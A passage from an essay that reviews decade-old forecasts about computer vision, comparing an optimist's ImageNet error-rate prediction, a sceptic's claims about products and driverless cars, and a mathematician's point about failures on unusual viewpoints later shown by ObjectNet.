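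The optimist's forecast for "the next few years" was wrong, because that phrase can hardly stretch beyond 2020, when trained people still beat the best model at recognising ImageNet's objects. But the optimist's one precise prediction was quite good. The best error rate in the ImageNet contest had roughly halved in 2014, so the optimist expected it to fall to about 3% in 2015, and it fell to 3.6%. The optimist's mistake was to treat a benchmark of labelled photographs as a measure of all vision.

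The sceptic was right about robot butlers and probably wrong about commercial success. By early 2025, ordinary phones could search their owners' photographs, taken in uncontrolled conditions, for a particular face or any dog. That feature came directly from the advances of the previous decade. The sceptic could reply that people don't buy a phone to search for dogs, or that the feature avoids the hard part of vision. Without a definition of "big" or of the hard part, the argument could go on indefinitely. A forecast that "at least one company will earn $1 billion a year from products that recognise objects in uncontrolled photographs" would have been much easier to settle.

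When another participant asked about driverless cars, the sceptic said the cars depended on laser sensors, GPS and stored maps, and that the computer vision of the time could never be reliable enough on its own. That claim remained true through the end of the ten years. Tesla launched supervised, camera-only taxis in Austin a few months later.

The best analysis came from a mathematician who worked on computer input devices and did not forecast a date. He pointed out that the machine's errors on ImageNet, unlike most of Karpathy's, were visual failures, on pictures with things like small objects or unusual angles. He thought such pictures might be rare in the contest but common in everyday life. He also knew from his work that a device that succeeds 99% of the time can be almost unusable because of the other 1%.

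His argument suggested a test that would have shown which side was right. If vision was nearly solved, accuracy should hardly fall on ordinary objects photographed from unusual angles. ObjectNet found a steep fall four years later, but the test could have been run in 2015, because it required household objects, cameras and people to put the objects in unusual positions, such as a chair on its side.
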